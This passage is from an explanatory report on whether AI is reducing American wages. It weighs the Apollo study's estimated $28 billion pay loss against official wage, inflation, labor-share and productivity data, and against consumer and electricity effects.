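The best official measure of raises is the Employment Cost Index, which tracks what employers pay for a fixed mix of jobs. Because the mix stays the same, the index doesn't fall when the economy loses well-paid jobs and gains low-paid ones. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), wages and salaries in private industry rose 3.1% in the year to September 2026 but fell 0.6% after inflation.

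| Twelve months to | Change in real wages |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | +0.6% |
| March 2026 | +0.1% |
| June 2026 | −0.3% or −0.4% |
| September 2026 | −0.6% |

The first two figures come from investingLive and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). For June, CNBC reported a 0.4% fall, according to 凤凰网, while Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026) reports 0.3%. One figure may cover private employers and the other all civilian workers.

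Private wages rose 3.6% before inflation in the year to September 2025, and 3.1% a year later. Smaller raises therefore account for about 0.5 points of the 1.2-point drop in real wage growth. The other 0.7 points came from higher inflation, which can be inferred from these figures to be about 3.0% in the first year and 3.7% in the second. If AI has led employers to give smaller raises, that could explain some of the 0.5 points, but not the 0.7 points from inflation.

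Reuters attributes the price increases mostly to the US-Israeli war with Iran, which made energy and fertilizer more expensive, and also to the AI investment boom. So AI may be lowering real wages by raising prices, a different route from the one Edlich and Slok consider. Reuters doesn't estimate how much the boom adds to inflation, but even 0.1 percentage points a year would cost the average worker more than the pay effect in the Apollo study.

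### Why do the pay measures differ?

Newspapers often report average hourly earnings instead, which is total pay divided by total hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent* reports that real pay fell 0.7% by this measure in the year to September. Much of that fall came in September, when hourly earnings rose 0.1% and prices rose 0.6%, according to Newsroom America's *Real Average Hourly Earnings Fall 0.5% in September* (2026).

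Real pay stopped falling in October but didn't recover its earlier losses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Wage Growth Reaches 3.1% as October CPI Rises 0.4%* (2026) reported that earnings and prices both rose 0.4%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings for all employees were unchanged in October* confirms that real pay was flat.

Average hourly earnings can fall even when nobody takes a pay cut. In an economy where 50 people earn $50 an hour and 50 earn $20, all working the same hours, the average is $35. If a $20 job replaces one of the $50 jobs, the average falls 0.9%, to $34.70, but the Employment Cost Index would not change.

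CNBC gave this kind of shift in the mix of jobs as one reason for weak pay growth, but it probably explains only a small part. Berger (2026), in *“Q3” Employment Cost Index (Preview)*, puts growth in average hourly earnings at 3.8% in September 2025 and 3.0% in the latest figures a year later. That slowdown of 0.8 percentage points compares with 0.5 for private wages in the Employment Cost Index. The changing mix of jobs can therefore account for roughly 0.3 points, and perhaps less, since the two measures also differ in other ways.

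The fixed mix is a drawback for studying AI, however, because the Employment Cost Index leaves out the pay an office worker loses if AI pushes them into a lower-paid job at a hotel. Average hourly earnings include that loss, but they also include the effects of people changing jobs for every other reason, so neither measure isolates AI's effect on pay.

### A cooling job market and expensive health insurance

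Employers have less reason to offer big raises when they aren't trying to recruit. Reuters describes hiring as lackluster and layoffs as historically low, and attributes some of the slowdown in pay growth to weak hiring. CNBC also noted that wages rose unusually fast during the labor shortages after the pandemic and that wage growth was now closer to its earlier pace.

The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. Berger points out that the job market is stronger by most measures than in late 2025, with faster employment growth and lower unemployment, yet pay growth has continued to slow, which he calls a mystery. Pay may take time to respond, since many people get a raise only once a year.

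The pattern across industries looks more like the end of the pandemic boom than an effect of AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab found the slowest wage growth in hotels and restaurants, at 2.6%, and the fastest in utilities, at 4.1%. That gap of 1.5 percentage points was down from 2.5 a year earlier. Growth had cooled most in the industries where it had been highest, such as transportation and warehousing. Cooks and warehouse workers are not the workers whose pay growth chatbots are most likely to slow.

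Health insurance is another part of the explanation. Employers' insurance costs are growing by about 6% a year, the fastest pace in about two decades. They make up 7.4% of what private employers spend on their workers. Berger estimates that each extra percentage point of growth in these costs could reduce wage growth by 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points, if employers offset all of it with smaller raises.

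Total compensation grew 3.4% in the year to September. If insurance costs had grown at the same rate instead of 6%, wages could have grown about 0.2 percentage points faster by Berger's rule of thumb. This is a rough calculation, and employers could also respond by offering worse plans. But 0.2 points is more than twice the annual effect that the Apollo study implies nationwide.

The Employment Cost Index also shows that private-sector wages rose 4.3% for union members in the year to September and 3.0% for nonunion workers. This could suggest that bargaining power matters, but union contracts often last several years, so some of these raises may be making up for earlier inflation.

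### Do exposed jobs stand out in the official data?

The index has figures for broad occupational groups but not for each of the 11 high-exposure occupations. About 70% of the workers Edlich and Slok count as affected are in sales or office jobs, such as customer service representative and wholesale sales representative. Most of the rest are in the management and professional group.

Adding up the quarterly changes in pay and benefits gives this comparison:

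| Private-industry workers | Year to September 2025 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management and professional | about +3.5% | about +3.6% |
| Sales and office | about +3.7% | about +2.7% |

Pay growth slowed by one percentage point in the group that contains most of the affected workers, but did not slow among managers and professionals. This is the part of the national data that best fits the Apollo study's account.

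This slowdown is weak evidence that AI is holding down pay. Sales pay growth alone fell from about 4.0% to 2.2%, and sales pay swings from quarter to quarter, probably because of commissions. The group also includes far more cashiers and shop assistants than exposed workers. The slowdown came in 2026, while Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025. The comparison shows no sign of a problem in the professional group, which includes programmers and financial analysts, but a fall in a few occupations would barely change such a large group's average.

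### Why is the labor share at a record low?

The labor share is the percentage of the value of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP.

Most of the decline in the labor share since 2000 happened before early 2024, at a time when few firms were getting much out of AI, although a falling share is what you would expect if employers were keeping the gains from AI. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares the latest figure with 63.9% in early 2000, but that number comes from a 2017 publication and may since have been revised. The share has fallen by about 2 percentage points since early 2024, by a rough calculation from the Bureau's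 indexes for all businesses, which means around four-fifths of the drop came earlier.

The labor share can also fall without employers paying anyone less or adopting new technology. Suppose an oil company sells a million barrels at $70 each and pays its workers $21 million. Labor's share of the sales is 30%. If a war raises the price to $100 and nothing else changes, the share falls to 21%.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. The first three rows below are the Bureau's figures for the business sector, published in September, and the last is calculated from them.

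| | Year to second quarter of 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.1% | +2.1% |
| Prices of what businesses produce | +2.0% | +4.7% |
| Pay and benefits per hour | +4.3% | +3.5% |
| Labor share | roughly unchanged | about −3% |

Productivity grew at the same rate in both years. If employers had suddenly begun to capture large gains from AI, we might expect it to have sped up as the labor share fell. Prices rose much faster and pay rose more slowly. The labor share fell because businesses charged more for each unit of output without passing the increase on to their staff.

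The size of the fall is also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series, updated on 5 November, implies a decline of about 1.8% over the same year, while the September figures implied almost twice as much. In the newer series, the share was still falling in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%.

Another measure shows a similar pattern. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. This share is lower than the Bureau's mainly because it covers a wider economy, including the rental value of homes, and counts none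 of self-employed people's earnings as pay, while the Bureau counts part of them.

Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter. That doesn't show that AI caused the increase, and Slok's own October note found flat margins at large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

Productivity might eventually be a better clue. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter while labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab had already suggested that early gains from AI could be one reason output was growing faster than hours. But quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the full year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a rate that matches the average since 1947.

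### How big is the Apollo effect for the whole country?

If 3.7% of workers earn 6.7% less than they otherwise would, and their pay is about average, total pay is about 0.25% lower (3.7% × 6.7%). Spread over 2023 to 2025, that is about 0.08 percentage points a year. The result is almost the same using the study's figure for the number of workers and the corrected 4.0% share.

Even that overstates how much AI could contribute to the recent slowdown. If AI takes 0.08 points off wage growth every year, it lowers growth this year and last year by the same amount. AI contributes to a slowdown only if its effect gets bigger. If the effect doubled in 2026, it would explain 0.08 points of the 1.2-point slowdown.

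Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The estimated loss of $28 billion a year is less than a quarter of 1% of that total. Crosby noted that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026. That increase is 14 times the estimated loss, so the $28 billion is too small to detect in national profit figures.

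The loss would be serious for the people affected, even if the national effect is small. Dividing $28 billion by 5.8 million workers gives about $4,800 each. That figure implies average pay of about $72,000, but many of these workers earn less. Someone earning $45,000 would lose about $3,000 a year, or roughly $250 a month before tax.

### Is $28 billion a lower bound?

Edlich and Slok argue that it is, because it leaves out people in related occupations who may also be affected and because the number of exposed workers is growing.

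The second argument is weak. It relies on official projections that the 11 occupations will grow from 5.8 million workers in 2022 to 5.9 million in 2032, an increase of less than 2%. By 2024, the number of customer service representatives, who make up almost half the group, had fallen 5.3%. If exposed occupations shrink, the total loss of pay within them could shrink too, even though the workers who had to leave might be much worse off.

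The first argument is better. The estimate excludes freelancers, jobs without an exposure score, and young people who never got hired. Any of these omissions could mean the true cost of AI is higher than estimated.

But $28 billion is a middle estimate that leaves some things out, and it's misleading to call it a lower bound. A lower bound has to hold even if the main estimate is too big. The standard error alone gives a 95% range of about 3.1% to 10.2% for the pay gap, which would put the loss between $13 billion and $43 billion. The slump in technology hiring and post-pandemic raises for low-paid workers could reduce the estimate further. The calculation also ignores any gains that AI brought to other workers.

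If the regression used the exposure scores themselves, the loss in the 11 occupations would be about half as large, and the effect on average pay would be about 0.12%.

However, the same reading also implies losses in jobs with lower scores. The average score among the 321 occupations is 0.17, which would mean a loss of about 1.1% compared with a job where nobody uses Claude. Since 30% of American workers are in jobs with a score of zero, the average loss across the workforce might be closer to 0.8%, or roughly $100 billion a year.

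I wouldn't put that number in a headline.

The calculation assumes that AI had no effect on jobs with a score of zero, and that pay falls in a straight line as the score rises. Many workers in the lowest-scoring jobs got large raises after the pandemic, so the calculation would count those raises as losses for everyone else. Spread over three years, the result is still less than 0.3 points a year.

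### Living standards are more than wages

A household's standard of living depends on what it can buy, how many hours its members have to work, and what it gets for free. Pay and living standards can therefore move in opposite directions.

If AI lets a company answer customers' questions more cheaply, competition may force the company to lower its prices, and customers then gain what workers lost. Axios noted that Wall Street tends to welcome slower wage growth because it eases inflation. There was little sign of lower prices in the year to mid-2026, when business-sector labor costs per unit of output rose 1.4% while prices rose 4.7%.

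**Hours and benefits.** Someone who does the same work in fewer hours for the same salary is better off, but the national figures don't show people working much less. Total hours in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2% in the year to the second quarter, and real weekly earnings fell in September by the same 0.5% as real hourly earnings. Benefits grew faster than wages, but with health insurance this can mean employers are paying more for the same care.

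**Income from capital.** Anyone who owns shares can gain from higher profits, including workers with retirement accounts. Groundwork Collaborative's *A Working Person's Woes* (2026) reports record corporate profits of $4.8 trillion and calculates that, after inflation, profits have grown more than four times as fast as workers' pay since the pandemic. Groundwork, which campaigns for workers' protections, blames the war and government policy as well as AI. The gains are clearly uneven, though, because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares. A customer service representative with a few thousand dollars in a pension fund won't gain enough to make up for a lost raise.

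Wage statistics also leave out the value people get from using AI tools. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that these tools had been worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid. They asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, then multiplied the average answer, $98, by about 82 million users and 12 months.

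That is more than three times the $28 billion, but we can't simply subtract one from the other. The $97 billion is the value people placed on a service in a survey, not income they can spend. It also goes to different people. A customer service representative who uses a chatbot at home might value it at about $1,200 a year, but would still be well behind after losing $3,000 in pay.

Data centers can also raise other people's electricity bills. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the PJM electricity market, estimated in 2025 that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough power capacity for one year. PJM serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, so the added cost is about $140 per person if customers end up paying all of it, although businesses would pay part.

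The effect may be different elsewhere. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. When a utility sells more electricity, each customer pays less toward power lines and other fixed costs. Prices rise when demand grows faster than the grid can supply, which is closer to the situation in PJM.

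These estimates cover different years and places, so they can't be added up to show AI's overall effect on American living standards. They do give some idea of who is likely to gain or lose. A well-paid professional who uses AI, owns shares and lives far from a strained power grid probably gains. A worker with no savings who lives in PJM territory and whose job is exposed to AI may lose in several ways. A nurse who uses a chatbot at home might notice only higher prices.

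### Could the effect on wages change later?

A small effect so far is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can do far more. In a 2025 paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu built a model in which AI first raises wages and later lowers them.

They divide the economy into intelligence work, such as planning and analysis, and physical work, such as building and delivering. The two complement each other. A delivery company benefits from better route planning, but eventually even perfect planning won't help much without more vans and drivers. AI capacity gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so firms automate intelligence work first and people move into physical jobs.

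Cheap intelligence has two opposing effects on wages. It makes the whole economy more productive, which pushes wages up. But as more people move into physical work, they share a limited amount of equipment, so each additional worker adds less, which pushes wages down. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, the first effect is stronger at first, but the second is stronger later because the benefit of adding more intelligence runs out.

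A simple example of the labor share, with numbers invented for this report, shows how this can happen. Suppose output per worker is 100 and workers get 60% of it, so average pay is 60.

| Stage | Output per worker | Labor share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Some automation | 130 | 50% | 65 |
| Much more automation | 143 | 40% | 57 |

In the second stage, workers get a smaller share of a much larger total output and are better off. By the third, output is growing more slowly and their share has kept falling, so they earn less than they did at the start.

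The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Wages can fall only if the share of people doing intelligence work shrinks, and even then a large enough rise in output can prevent the fall. The later fall is steeper if firms can easily substitute intelligence for physical work. If physical equipment also became cheap and plentiful, each worker would have more to work with and wages would be higher.

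The model doesn't directly support the Apollo result. Average wages rise in its early stage, and pay falls later because of where people work, not because employers have gained the power to hold it down. The model also doesn't cover particular occupations, so customer service pay could fall behind even while the average rises. It does show that the first few years of data are a poor guide to the long run, whatever they show.
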